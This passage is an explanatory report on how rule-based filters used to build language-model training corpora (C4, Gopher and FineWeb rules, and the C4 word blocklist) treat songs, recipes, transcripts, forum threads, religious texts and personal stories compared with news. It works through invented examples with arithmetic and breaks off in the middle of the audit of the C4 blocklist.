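# How different kinds of web writing survive the rule-based filtering of language-model training data

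## Registers, filter cascades and how survival is counted

Developers of large language models take most of their training text from crawls of the web. The main public source is Common Crawl, an archive that automated programs have been filling since 2008. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts its size at around 250 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion more added each month. Developers run the crawl through a sequence of filters, or filter cascade, and keep only the pages that pass every filter. Many of the filters are hand-written tests on surface features such as word count, punctuation and repeated lines.

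The web holds news, encyclopedia articles, songs, recipes, forum threads, interview transcripts, sermons and personal stories, which differ in many of the features that the tests measure. A cascade may therefore keep a much larger share of some kinds than of others. No published study appears to follow all of them through one complete cascade. The available evidence is partial and based on different counts, and interpreting it takes some vocabulary and a little arithmetic.

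### Register, topic and quality

Linguists call a kind of writing in this sense a register. Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, define it as a variety of language that goes with a particular situation of use, including people's purposes in that situation. To describe a register, they look at the situation, the words and structures common in it, and how the situation explains them. Their main example is conversation. People who talk face to face about their own lives often use *I*, *you* and questions. A news reporter addresses nobody in particular and usually leaves out personal feelings, so these are rarer in news reports. Both registers contain pronouns and nouns, but in different proportions.

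Register matters for filtering because of this link between situation and wording. A song repeats lines because it has a chorus, and a recipe lists ingredients in short lines without full stops because a cook has to measure from it. A rule on repeated lines or closing punctuation does not account for these reasons, but it still sorts pages partly by situation, whether or not its designers meant it to. Biber (2012), in *Register as a predictor of linguistic variation*, argues that the average pattern in a general corpus does not accurately describe any single register. A threshold tuned on a mixed crawl plausibly has the same weakness. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a recent training corpus, makes this complaint about the widely copied rules from DeepMind's Gopher model, arguing that their thresholds suit general web text and remove too much specialised material.

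A text's topic is separate from its register. Bread can be the topic of a recipe, a news report on wheat prices or a forum quarrel about sourdough. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes sorting web text into 24 topics, including politics, before deciding how much of each to use. It does not sort the text by format, so a forum thread and a news article about the same election can end up under the same topic.

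Developers often reduce quality, meaning a page's worth as training material, to a yes or a no. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) object in *Register Always Matters* that this binary leaves out what different kinds of text contribute. A text's kind is separate from its quality, since a news story or a forum answer can be good or bad, but in practice filtering for quality can also favour some kinds of text over others. *propella-1* (2026), which presents a set of models for labelling training documents, points out that filters based on perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts a text) favour writing that resembles Wikipedia and penalise conversational text, however valuable.

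Skantsi and Laippala (2023) explain in *Analyzing the unrestricted web* that computing papers tend to use "genre" for roughly what corpus linguists call register. Biber and Conrad use "genre" more narrowly, for the conventional structure of a complete text, such as the way a letter opens and closes. A register can be as broad as academic prose or as specific as the methods sections of medical papers, and many web pages mix several registers. In CORE, a large hand-labelled sample of the English web, at least three of four annotators agreed on the register of 69% of documents. This uncertainty in classification also affects any survival figure broken down by register.

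This report compares six kinds of writing (songs, recipes, forum threads, transcripts, religious text and personal stories) against a baseline of news and explanatory prose. The scheme that Myntti and colleagues use puts recipes under How-to-Instructions, forums under Interactive Discussion, lyrics and poems under Lyrical, and interviews and speeches under Spoken. Sermons have no main class of their own and share Opinion with reviews. Blogs share Narrative with news, so a single figure for Narrative can mix personal stories with news from the baseline.

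### From crawl to corpus

The first step is text extraction, in which a program tries to pull the main text out of a crawled page's HTML code and leave the menus, advertisements and footers behind. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) chose a tool called trafilatura because it had done best in an earlier test, which covered only blog posts and news articles. They reported that the finding held more broadly, but acknowledged that these pages are a narrow subset of the web.

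Language identification comes next. A small classifier estimates which language a page is in, and Penedo and colleagues dropped pages that weren't in English or whose best score fell below 0.65. At this point 48% of the original documents remained.

Penedo and colleagues then applied heuristic rules. Some filter whole documents by length, symbols or internal repetition. Others delete single lines, such as navigation buttons and like counters. If these deletions removed more than 5% of a document, the whole document was discarded. *FLUX* (2026), a more recent pipeline, has the same 5% limit. After the rules were applied, 23% of the crawl's documents remained.

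Deduplication follows, removing exact copies, near-copies (found by comparing compact fingerprints of documents) and, in some pipelines, long passages that recur across pages. A quality classifier, a trained model, then scores each remaining page, usually by its similarity to a reference set. It runs last, when far fewer pages remain, because it needs the most computation. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes one open pipeline, DCLM-Baseline, that keeps only the top 10% by this score. *KORMo* (2025), a report on a Korean model, describes the same sequence of rules, deduplication and quality filtering.

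Penedo and colleagues left out the quality classifier because they worried that a trained filter would introduce unwanted biases. They kept to simple rules and called this principle "neutral filtering". The question here is whether simple rules are in fact neutral between registers.

Filters can run in different orders. Ettinger and colleagues moved language identification behind most of the rules to save computing time, and they note that their filters are commutative, meaning that the same documents survive in any order. Strictly, that holds only for filters that assess each page separately and leave its text unchanged. Removing lines from a page changes the word count that a later length rule measures, and deduplication depends on which other pages remain. Order also affects the removal counts. Where developers attribute each removal to the step that made it, a page that would fail three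 rules is counted only under the one that ran first.

### Survival rate and share

A register's survival rate is the share of it that remains after filtering. Ettinger and colleagues use the term for their whole crawl, which filtering reduced from 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion before deduplication. They report a survival rate of 15.1%.

To see what filtering does to the mix, write p(r) for the share of register r in the crawl and s(r) for its survival rate. Its share afterwards is

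p′(r) = p(r)s(r) / Σₖ p(k)s(k)

where the sum runs over all registers k, with each page counted in one register only. The bottom line is simply the survival rate of the whole crawl. Dividing s(r) by it gives the relative survival of the register, and the new share is the old share multiplied by that number. A register with relative survival below 1 loses share.

Suppose a register makes up 5% of a crawl, and filtering keeps 20% of its text and 50% of everything else. The register's surviving text is 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.010 of the original crawl, and the other surviving text is 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475. The register's new share is 0.010 / 0.485, or about 2.1%, and its relative survival is about 0.41. The register has lost four fifths of its text but only about three fifths of its share, because the rest of the crawl shrank as well.

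If everything else had also survived at 20%, the cascade would have been much harsher, but the register would still hold its 5% share. A register can even lose most of its pages and gain share if the others lose a larger fraction of theirs. A pipeline's effect on the mix therefore can't be determined from its overall severity, only from the survival rate of each register.

Albalak and colleagues describe the same process in general terms. Each filter has a function that assigns every piece of text a number and a mechanism that turns the number into a decision. Developers combine several filters, which changes the distribution of the dataset. The register mix is one way to describe that distribution.

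### Small differences across many rules

A page has to pass every rule, so if failures are independent, a register's survival rate is the product of its pass rates. If eight rules each pass 99% of a register's pages, the register keeps 0.99⁸, or about 92%. At 95% per rule, it keeps about 66%. A difference of four points per rule therefore grows to 26 points after eight rules, and the register with the lower pass rate survives at only 72% of the rate of the other.

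Failures are rarely independent, though. A page of a dozen words fails a minimum-length rule and may well fail a rule that asks for common English words, and the second failure costs nothing because the page has already gone. The multiplication stays exact if each rate refers only to pages that reached the rule in question. It goes wrong when one multiplies rates that each refer to the whole crawl. How wrong depends on the overlap:

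| Pass rate of each of eight rules | Kept if no page fails twice | Kept if failures are independent | Kept if the same pages fail every rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 92.3% | 99% |
| 95% | 60% | 66.3% | 95% |
| 90% | 20% | 43.0% | 90% |

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, applied the Gopher rules to pages sampled from 10.3 million websites and recorded how many failed each of eight groups of rules. Among pages from organisations' sites, 20.3% failed on length, 14.1% on repetition and 10.1% on common words, and at most 3.7% failed each of the other five groups. If these failures were independent, the rules would have removed about 42% of the pages, but they removed 28.3%. For individuals' sites, the corresponding figures are about 38% and 25.9%. The loss for organisations had to fall between 20.3%, the largest single rate, and about 50%, the sum of all eight, and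 it was much closer to the minimum.

The stages of a pipeline may not all overlap to the same degree. *Dolma* (2024), the paper on an open corpus of three trillion tokens, reports generally low correlations between its filters. The Gopher rules and deduplication correlate negatively, because the rules catch random strings of characters, which hardly ever have duplicates. When failures overlap less than chance would predict, the true loss is larger than the product of the survival rates suggests. Overlap may also vary by register. A song that fails on repetition might also fail on punctuation, while a transcript might fail on only one of them.

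The two ways of counting also make tables hard to compare. Lucy and colleagues count a page under every rule it fails, so their eight rates add up to far more than the total loss. In *Olmo 3*, the losses by step add up to the total, which means each document counts once. A rate of 20% for length rules in one table and 40% in the other does not by itself show that one pipeline is twice as strict.

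### Documents and tokens

Most rules keep or remove whole documents, but a model trains on tokens, the words and parts of words into which software splits a text. A register's share of a corpus can differ depending on whether documents or tokens are counted. *Beyond the English Web* (Repo, Skantsi and colleagues, 2021) reports that lyrical texts (songs and poems) make up 1.32% of the documents in CORE and spoken texts 1.21%. But the average lyrical text has 468 words and the average spoken one 2,047, so the spoken texts contain about four times as many words in total.

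The survival rates for documents and words also differ when a filter treats long and short pages differently. For example, in an invented set of 100 song pages, 60 have 100 words each and 40 have 600. A rule that removes the short pages keeps 40% of the documents and 80% of the words. The share of documents measures how many songs survive, but the share of words is closer to what the model is trained on.

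Published figures count losses in either documents or tokens. *Olmo 3* reports the losses from its rules in documents, whereas *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports them in tokens. Its rule against pages where few lines end in punctuation, for example, removes 10.14% of tokens. Penedo and colleagues switch from documents to tokens partway through their chart of successive losses. Measures of size and document count differ most in the deduplication of *Olmo 3*, where removing repeated passages cut 14% of the text in bytes but reduced the number of documents only from 9.8 to 9.7 billion. Document losses can't be converted to token losses, or the reverse, without the lengths of the removed pages.

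### When a low rate is a mistake

Much of what the rules remove should be removed. Penedo and colleagues describe a significant fraction of crawled pages as machine-generated spam, mostly keyword lists, boilerplate and strings of special characters. Some registers probably contain more junk than others. If 80% of the forum pages in a crawl were login notices and empty threads, a 20% survival rate for forums would be about right.

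Deciding whether a loss is a mistake therefore requires judging the pages that were lost. There is evidence that the rules make mistakes. *propella-1* cites a 2025 finding that standard heuristic filtering removes 18% of high-quality tokens, and that switching the rules off for high-quality documents improved the resulting models. That figure covers web text in general. Myntti and colleagues trained on a less thoroughly cleaned version of their corpus because cleaning might affect certain registers more than others. A fair test would compare the survival rates of pages of equal quality, such as readable sermons and readable news.

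## How each filter rule treats a song, a recipe, a transcript, a forum thread, a sermon and a personal story

Developers often publish their filter rules with exact thresholds, so anyone can check by hand whether a readable page of each kind would pass. Three sets of rules appear in many pipelines. Google researchers wrote one for the C4 corpus in 2019, DeepMind wrote another for its Gopher model in 2021, and FineWeb's developers added their own in 2024.

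### The C4 and Gopher rules

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, holds about 750 GB of English text from the April 2019 crawl. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues found in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) that most of the text in the crawl was gibberish or boilerplate, such as menus and error messages. Their best-known rule keeps a line only if it ends in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. A line also needs at least three words, and a page at least five sentences.

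Raffel and colleagues also deleted any line with the word "Javascript", and any page with a curly bracket, the placeholder text "lorem ipsum" or a word from a public list of obscenities. When the same three consecutive sentences appeared more than once in the corpus, they kept one copy. Public code for the C4 rules counts sentences after deleting lines, so only sentences in the surviving lines help a page reach the minimum of five. It also deletes lines that end in an ellipsis, even though their last character is a full stop.

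The Gopher rules remove whole pages. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, describe using them on MassiveWeb, the web portion of Gopher's training data. Like Penedo and colleagues, they avoided a quality classifier for fear of bias, including the loss of dialects. A page has to meet all of these conditions:

- It has between 50 and 100,000 words, with a mean word length of 3 to 10 characters.
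- It has at most one hash sign, and at most one ellipsis, for every ten words.
- At most 90% of its lines start with a bullet point, and at most 30% end in an ellipsis.
- At least 80% of its words contain a letter.
- It contains at least two of the words *the*, *be*, *to*, *of*, *and*, *that*, *have* and *with*.

A second group of Gopher rules limits how much a page can repeat lines, paragraphs and n-grams (sequences of n words). Rae and colleagues observed that heavily repetitive pages are often uninformative. Repetitive training data may also be part of the reason language models tend to repeat themselves when they generate text.

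| What the rule measures | Highest share allowed |
|---|---|
| Repeated lines, as a share of all lines | 30% |
| Repeated paragraphs, as a share of all paragraphs | 30% |
| Characters in repeated lines | 20% |
| Characters in repeated paragraphs | 20% |
| Characters in the most frequent sequence of 2, 3 or 4 words | 20%, 18%, 16% |
| Characters in all repeated sequences of 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 words | 15%, 14%, 13%, 12%, 11%, 10% |

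Gopher's only rule on how a line ends is the ellipsis limit. C4 removes repetition within a page only if three whole sentences recur. The two sets therefore catch different pages, and some developers use both. *Dolma* describes a pipeline with every Gopher rule plus C4's punctuation rule. The Gopher rules together marked 15.23% of characters for removal, and the punctuation rule alone marked 22.73%. The paper also lists pages without "prose-like" content among the things that cleaning should remove, so some of the preference for prose was deliberate.

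The Gopher rules are still in use. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) applies the quality rules early and the repetition rules after them. Other recent developers have loosened individual limits, and Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) report better results from relying less on heuristic rules.

### Why FineWeb replaced C4's punctuation rule

FineWeb's developers applied the Gopher rules at their original thresholds, removed near-duplicates and then tested further rules one at a time. Each test was an ablation, a comparison between models whose training data differs only in whether a given step was applied. According to *The FineWeb Datasets*, they trained two 1.71-billion-parameter models on each version of the data, using about 28 billion tokens per model.

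The developers first tried C4's rules on the crawl that C4 came from. The punctuation rule gave the largest single gain on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, but it removed around 30% of tokens. A rule on word lengths removed 4.3% and the curly-bracket rule 2.8%, while the rules on "lorem ipsum", Javascript and policy notices each removed less than 0.5%. All the rules except the punctuation rule together removed about 7% and performed better than the punctuation rule alone. The developers adopted that combination because the punctuation rule removed too much text.

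HellaSwag is a narrow test of the value of the removed text. A rule that favours complete sentences may well help a model finish sentences, regardless of its effect on the model's knowledge of songs or recipes. *The FineWeb Datasets* acknowledges that its evaluation covered only academic benchmarks.

To find replacements, the developers compared two versions of an old crawl, one of which had produced better models than the other. They measured more than 50 features of each and looked for values that were more common in the worse version. Three of the resulting rules went into FineWeb:

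| FineWeb removes a page if | Tokens removed |
|---|---|
| 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation | 10.14% |
| 10% or more of its characters are in repeated lines | 12.47% |
| 67% or more of its lines are shorter than 30 characters | 3.73% |

The three rules together removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a longer online account of the work, reports that the pages removed by the 12% rule had more short lists or consisted only of layout text such as "Home" and "Sign up". That is a good reason for the rule, but the comparison did not separate lists in navigation menus from lists in recipes.

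The appendix of *The FineWeb Datasets* reports a variant of the 12% rule that is relevant to songs and captions. The variant kept pages on which no line ended in punctuation, and it removed 5.82% of tokens instead of 10.14%. Such pages therefore made up over two fifths of the text that the 12% rule removed. Keeping them lowered the average score from 42.85 to 42.72, but with two training runs per version, that difference could easily be noise, so it is weak evidence for removing all those pages.

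A test of short lines gave a similar result. Removing every page whose lines averaged fewer than 56 characters gave a score of 42.12. Removing apparently only half of those pages gave 42.93, the highest score in the appendix. The scores are too close to rank the rules firmly, but they do not suggest that pages of short lines are worthless.

The paper gives two thresholds for repeated lines: 0.1 (10% of characters) in the main text and 0.01 (1%) in the appendix. If 12.47% of tokens came from pages where repeated lines made up at least 10% of the characters, repeated lines would make up at least 1.2% of the characters in the whole crawl. Hugging Face reports averages of 0.53% and 0.58% for two older crawls after the same deduplication. These figures suggest that 0.01 is correct, but they are not conclusive because the test used a different crawl. At 1%, a single repeated line can remove a short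 page. The samples below are judged at 10%, with the result at 1% given where it differs.

### Deleting lines and deleting pages

A page rule keeps or discards a whole page, but C4's line rule removes individual lines, so a page can count as kept even after losing most of its words.

A page with 100 lines, 13 of which end in punctuation, passes FineWeb's 12% rule and keeps all 100 lines. C4 would keep at most 13 of them, and those may not have been next to each other on the page. NVIDIA's *stages.text.filters.heuristic_filter*, the documentation for a widely available set of filters, describes a filter that similarly applies C4's rule to whole pages. This filter discards a page if more than 85% of its sentences have no closing punctuation and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

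But a rule that deletes lines can remove a menu from a good article, while a rule that filters whole pages has to keep both or discard both. *FinerWeb-10BT* (Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter, 2025) also filters by line, but it used a language model instead of fixed rules to label the lines of 20,000 documents.

### Songs

Suppose a song has twelve different verse lines and a four-line chorus, and every line has six words and 28 characters. If the page prints the chorus in full three times, it has 12 + (3 × 4) = 24 lines. Eight of them repeat an earlier line, and 8/24 is 33%, so the page is over Gopher's 30% limit and is removed.

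If the chorus appears only twice, four of the page's 20 lines are repeats, or 20%, and the song passes the test on repeated lines. The test on characters is stricter, and Gopher removes a page if repeated lines contain more than 20% of its characters. Every line is the same length, so the repeats contain exactly 20% and the song passes. If the chorus lines had 31 characters instead of 28, the four repeats would contain 124 of 584 characters, or 21.2%, and the song would fail.

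The song still fails the n-gram rules. Its chorus is 24 words long, and the second chorus repeats every sequence of five to ten words from the first. The repeated words are 24 of the song's 120, or about 20% of its characters. The limits range from 15% for five-word sequences down to 10% for ten-word ones. With two choruses, the song would need 40 lines, 32 of them verse, to get down to 10%. Few popular songs with a four-line chorus have that much verse.

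These calculations count only the later copies of a line as repeats. NVIDIA's code does the same, measuring how much a page shrinks when it removes duplicates. Other public code counts every copy of a repeated line, including the first. By that method, the song with two choruses has eight repeated lines out of 20, or 40%, and fails the test it had passed, although the threshold is 30% in both versions.

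The transcriber's habits can matter as much. If the page prints the chorus once and then writes only "Chorus" where it returns, its lyrics don't repeat and the song passes all the repetition rules, as does a ballad without a chorus.

Neither song passes FineWeb's additional rules. Lyrics pages usually omit punctuation at the ends of lines, so the share of lines ending in punctuation is zero, below the 12% threshold. All the lines in this example are also shorter than 30 characters, and the limit for such lines is 67%. The version with two full choruses also fails the rule on repeated lines, because its 20% is twice the higher of the two published thresholds. A ballad passes that rule but still fails on punctuation and line length.

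C4 deletes every line of an unpunctuated lyric but can keep part of a carefully punctuated one. Suppose the two-chorus version has three verses of four lines, and each verse and chorus ends in a full stop, with commas or nothing at the other line ends. C4 then keeps only the last line of each stanza. The five remaining lines, two of them the same line of the chorus, count as five sentences, so the page passes with 30 of its 120 words. Poems also lose lines wherever a sentence runs past the end of a line.

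### Recipes

An invented recipe for lemon cake has a title, the headings "Ingredients" and "Method", ten ingredient lines and five steps. Each ingredient line has four words, such as "2 cups plain flour", and each step is a 16-word sentence on its own line. The page has 18 lines and 125 words.

C4 deletes the recipe's title, headings and ingredients because none of those lines ends in a full stop. The five steps remain, and their five sentences are the minimum C4 requires to keep a page. The page keeps 80 of its 125 words, or 64%. A cook reading what remains would know to fold in the flour but not how much to use.

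Gopher keeps the full recipe. It requires at least 80% of words to contain a letter, and 92% of the recipe's 125 words do. The other ten are numerals. The ingredient list alone would fail, because one word in four would be a numeral. Spacing also affects the percentage, since "250g" is one word with a letter, while "250 g" is two words, one of them without a letter.

The recipe would pass the bullet-point rule even if every ingredient and step had a bullet, since that would be 15 of 18 lines, or 83%, and the limit is 90%. The code may also miss some bullets. NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.stages.text.utils.constants* lists a dozen bullet characters, but not the ordinary hyphen or asterisk that many people type, so the code would count no bullets in a list marked with hyphens.

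FineWeb's rule on short lines removes the whole recipe, because the title, headings and ingredients are all shorter than 30 characters and make up 13 of the 18 lines, or 72%. Two more steps on lines of their own would lower the share to 13 of 20, or 65%, and FineWeb would keep the whole recipe, including the ingredients. If the cook instead wrote the method as one paragraph, 13 of the 14 lines would be short and only one would end in punctuation. The page would then fail two of FineWeb's rules, although C4 would keep that paragraph.

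Recipe blogs often open with a long story before the ingredients. Adding six paragraphs about a grandmother's kitchen would lengthen this page to 24 lines and lower the share of short lines to 54%, which passes. The bare recipe, which a cook might prefer, is less likely to pass than the version with the story.

### Transcripts

Transcripts range from carefully edited interviews to raw captions, and the rules treat the two very differently. An edited interview between two people might have 20 properly punctuated turns of about 200 characters each, with the speaker's name on a separate line above each turn. Of its 40 lines, 20 are names, and 18 of those repeat an earlier line. Gopher removes the interview because 45% of its lines are repeats, which is over Gopher's limit for duplicate lines.

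If each name has 12 characters, the 18 repeats make up 216 of the interview's 4,240 characters, or about 5%. The interview therefore passes Gopher's character limit of 20% and FineWeb's limit of 10%, although it would fail at 1%. It would also pass Gopher's line test if the page put each name at the start of the turn, followed by a colon, because then no complete line would repeat.

C4 deletes the speakers' names from the same interview, since they have no closing punctuation and probably fewer than three words, but keeps the speech. The questions and answers then follow one another with nothing to show who is speaking.

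Automatic captions often have no punctuation. A transcript might have captions of seven words and 35 characters each, with a timestamp such as "00:04:12" on the line above each one. A timestamp counts as one word without a letter, so seven in every eight words (87.5%) contain letters, and the page passes Gopher's rule on words with letters. It probably passes the other Gopher rules too, because speech is full of common words and each timestamp is different. Because no line ends in punctuation, C4 deletes every line and FineWeb removes the page. Joining the captions into one block wouldn't help unless someone also added at least a full stop at the end.

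Subtitle files do worse under the Gopher rules. Each caption usually comes with a sequence number, a start time, an arrow and an end time, which makes four items without letters. If each caption has seven words, 7 of every 11 items contain letters, or 64%, and the page fails because it needs 80%. It would need 16 words per caption to pass. Captions are rarely that long, because viewers have to read them quickly.

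Other transcription conventions can also make a transcript fail, though they have little to do with the worth of what was said. Television captions in capital letters fail NVIDIA's version of the common-word rule, which matches only lowercase forms to remove pages with too many capitals. A transcript that marks pauses with ellipses fails the Gopher symbol rule if it has more than one ellipsis for every ten words.

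### Forum threads

Many threads are too short. A 20-word question with two 12-word replies has 44 words, and Gopher requires 50. C4 has no minimum word count for a page, but it requires five sentences on lines with closing punctuation. A reply such as "thanks, that fixed it" has enough words, but C4 deletes it because it has no full stop.

In longer threads, the problem tends to be text that the forum software adds, such as signatures. If four members each write three one-line posts, and each member signs every post with the same one-line quotation, the thread has 24 lines. Each signature appears three times, so eight of the lines, or 33%, are repeats. The song with three choruses has the same count, and Gopher removes the thread for the same reason.

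If posts are 160 characters long and signatures 60, the repeated lines make up 480 of the thread's 2,640 characters, or 18%. That is under Gopher's character limit but over FineWeb's, so the thread would fail FineWeb's rule too. Button labels can have the same effect. A thread with no signatures but with "Reply" after each of its twelve posts has 11 repeated lines out of 24. Whether those lines appear depends on the earlier text extraction.

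C4's rule of deleting lines without closing punctuation can help a forum thread. It removes signatures and buttons that lack this punctuation and leaves any properly punctuated posts. A pipeline that deletes lines before checking for repetition could therefore keep a thread that it would discard if it checked for repetition first.

Quoting is harder to fix. Suppose the twelve posts have 30 words each and two members quote an earlier post in full before answering it. The quotations add 60 words to the original 360, so they make up 14.3% of the thread. That is under the 15% limit for repeated five-word sequences but over the 14% limit for six-word ones and the limits for longer sequences, so the two quotations are enough to get the thread removed.

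Rae and colleagues wrote their rules with social media in mind, complaining that it can lack "context, coherence, or substance". Question-and-answer sites and social media are still among the 20 largest sources in MassiveWeb by tokens, so the rules evidently do not exclude forums as a class. However, DeepMind used its own text extraction, and a list of the largest sources does not show how many pages those sources lost.

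### Sermons, scripture and litanies

A sermon in ordinary paragraphs easily passes all three sets of rules, even if it has a refrain. If a 2,000-word sermon uses one five-word phrase 20 times, the 19 later uses account for 95 words, which is less than 5% of the text, and Gopher allows 15%. A sermon posted as raw captions would fail for the same reasons other raw captions do.

In a chapter of scripture with 20 verses of 25 words each, the verse numbers count as words without letters, but they make up only 20 of 520 words, or about 4%, so Gopher keeps the page. If each verse has its own line, C4 deletes the verses that end in a comma, a colon or a semicolon, as many do. If eight of the 20 do, C4 deletes those eight, often in the middle of a sentence, and keeps the other twelve with no sign of the gaps. FineWeb keeps the whole chapter because 60% of its lines end in sentence-ending punctuation.

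C4's rule on duplicates can also remove familiar religious texts, because it keeps only one copy of any three-sentence passage. A well-known prayer of three or more sentences appears on many sites, so a sermon that quotes it may lose the quotation and keep the commentary. Hymns and popular lyrics would also be removed as duplicates if C4's punctuation rule had not already removed them.

A litany repeats its response because the congregation has to know it by heart. A leader might read 15 petitions of 90 characters, each followed by the response "Lord, hear our prayer." Of the 30 lines, 14 (47%) repeat an earlier one, so Gopher removes the page. The litany also exceeds the 16% limit on the most frequent four-word sequence, because the 22-character response occurs 15 times and makes up 330 of the 1,680 characters, or 19.6%.

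FineWeb's rule on repeated lines would remove the litany as well, at either threshold. C4 would keep all of it, since every line ends in a full stop and even the response has four words. If the congregation answered only "Amen.", C4 would delete the responses as too short and keep the petitions. Caption text without punctuation passes Gopher's rules, but C4 removes all of it. A pipeline that applies both Gopher's and C4's rules removes both the litany and the captions.

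### Personal stories and news

News is a useful control because it has most of the features that help a text pass the rules. An invented 450-word report has 15 lines: a headline, a byline, a date and twelve paragraphs. All the paragraphs end in punctuation, so 80% of the lines do, and only the byline and date are shorter than 30 characters. The report passes Gopher and FineWeb unchanged. C4 deletes the headline, byline and date but keeps the story.

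Even news can lose text, because one public version of the C4 rules accepts a straight quotation mark at the end of a paragraph but deletes the paragraph if the mark is curly. News paragraphs often end in quotations, so the filter can remove what people said. This loss is minor compared with losing a recipe's ingredient list.

DeepMind applied the Gopher quality and repetition rules only to MassiveWeb. It took books and some news articles from separate collections, so those texts skipped the rules that a song on the web had to pass.

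On these rules alone, a 700-word personal story in nine plain paragraphs, such as a blogger's account of a parent's illness, should do as well as the news report. No rule tests for *I* or *my*, for feelings or for the past tense. Gopher's list of eight common words includes no personal pronouns, but any story of that length will contain *the* and *to*, which are on the list.

Whether a personal story survives depends on how informally it is written. C4 removes paragraphs that end in an emoji or a smiley. Gopher rejects a ten-line post if four of its lines end in an ellipsis, because its limit is 30%, and it rejects a 45-word anecdote as too short. Very short lines used for dramatic effect count against a page in FineWeb. These rules probably affect personal stories on social media more than those on blogs.

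The table shows what the rules imply for the invented samples, but it doesn't measure how many real pages survive. It assumes text extraction preserves the line breaks, and it leaves out C4's word list and removal of duplicates across pages. FineWeb applies the Gopher rules first, so a page must pass the rules in both of the last two columns to enter that corpus.

| Sample | C4 | Gopher | FineWeb's added rules |
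|---|---|---|---|
| Song with full choruses, no punctuation | Deletes every line | Removes the page for repetition | Remove the page for punctuation, repetition and short lines |
| Ballad without a chorus, no punctuation | Deletes every line | Keeps the page | Remove the page for punctuation and short lines |
| Recipe with ten ingredients and five steps | Keeps the method, deletes the ingredients | Keeps the page | Remove the page for short lines |
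| Edited interview with names on separate lines | Keeps the speech, deletes the names | Removes the page for repeated lines | Keep the page at a 10% repetition limit, remove it at 1% |
| Captions with timestamps, no punctuation | Deletes every line | Keeps the page if timestamps are sparse | Remove the page for punctuation |
| Forum thread with signatures | Keeps punctuated posts, deletes unpunctuated signatures | Removes the page for repeated lines | Remove the page for repetition |
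| Sermon in paragraphs | Keeps the text | Keeps the page | Keep the page |
| Scripture with one verse per line | Deletes verses that end in commas, colons or semicolons | Keeps the page | Keep the page |
| Litany with a repeated response | Keeps the text | Removes the page for repetition | Remove the page for repetition |
| Personal story in paragraphs | Keeps the text | Keeps the page | Keep the page |
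| News report | Keeps the story, deletes the headline and byline | Keeps the page | Keep the page |

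## The 2021 audit of C4: what a word blocklist removed

When building C4, Raffel and colleagues removed every page that contained any word on a public list of obscenities, regardless of the word's meaning in context or the page's length, punctuation and layout. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined how this rule affected pages by subject, dialect and source. It did not examine register, so any conclusion about songs or forum threads is an inference.

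### C4 with and without the list

Google's lawyers let the C4 team publish the code but not the corpus, according to Orr's 2023 essay *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, which is based on an interview with one of C4's creators. Running the code cost thousands of dollars. Dodge and colleagues put three versions of the data online. The last column and last row of this table are calculated from their totals.

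| Version | Pages | Tokens | Tokens per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| English pages, no other filter | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion | about 1,270 |
| All filters except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion | about 500 |
| Full C4 | 365 million | 156 billion | about 430 |
| Difference made by the word list | 30 million | 42 billion | about 1,400 |

The second and third versions differ only in the word list, so comparing them isolates its effect. The list removed 7.6% of the pages but 21% of the tokens, because the pages removed were on average more than three times as long as the pages kept.

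A rule that removes a page for a single listed word is more likely to remove long pages than short ones. If each word has the same small chance q of being on the list, a page of n words survives with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. *Study Reveals Americans Lead Online Profanity Rates Among English-Speaking Countries* (Ozzy, 2025) gives a rough value for q, reporting that swear words make up 0.036% of American online text in a study of 1.7 billion words. At that rate, a page of 468 words, the average for lyrical texts in CORE, has an 84% chance of surviving, while a page of 2,047 words, the average for spoken texts, has a 48% chance.

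More frequent swearing lowers a page's chance of survival, as greater length does. At ten times the rate of swearing, the 468-word page would survive only 18% of the time. In practice, swear words tend to cluster on certain pages, so more pages survive than the formula predicts. But C4's list also includes words that are not swearing, such as "sex", so it can remove pages that contain no swearing.

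The blocklist also affected the vocabulary of T5, the model that Raffel and colleagues trained on C4. They built its English vocabulary from the filtered text, which contains none of the listed words, so T5 splits "sex" into "s" and "ex".

### Why C4 had a word list

Developers had good reason to want a filter of this kind. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) searched Common Crawl for sexual and hateful text and warned that even a small proportion of it in training data could lead a model to produce more. They had in mind products that children may use, such as chatbots and toys. In their tests, filtering by perplexity removed many sexual websites but missed much of the hate speech.

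The list came from the image library Shutterstock, which used it to keep certain words out of its search suggestions. Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* gives the test for including a word: "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" That test is sensible for autocomplete, where the user loses one suggestion if a word is listed by mistake, but in C4 the same mistake removes a whole page.

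C4's creators knew the list was crude. Orr reports that none of the nine engineers on the T5 team was responsible for the dataset, and that Google would not let them release a list of their own. The creator he interviewed called the existing list "the best bad option", and said the loss of text about marginalised people was "somewhat expected but not intended".

### What the excluded pages were about

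Dodge and colleagues used an algorithm to sort a random sample of 100,000 excluded pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters were largely sexual, and these held 31% of the pages. Other clusters covered science, medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

The other 69% included clusters of hate speech. Medical advice can also end up in a largely sexual cluster, and pornography in a medical one, so the 31% is a rough estimate. It still suggests that most of the excluded pages were not pornographic.

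The audit also covered mentions of identity groups. For each of 22 groups of terms, Dodge and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information between mentioning the group and being removed:

PMI = log [ P(removed | mention) / P(removed) ]

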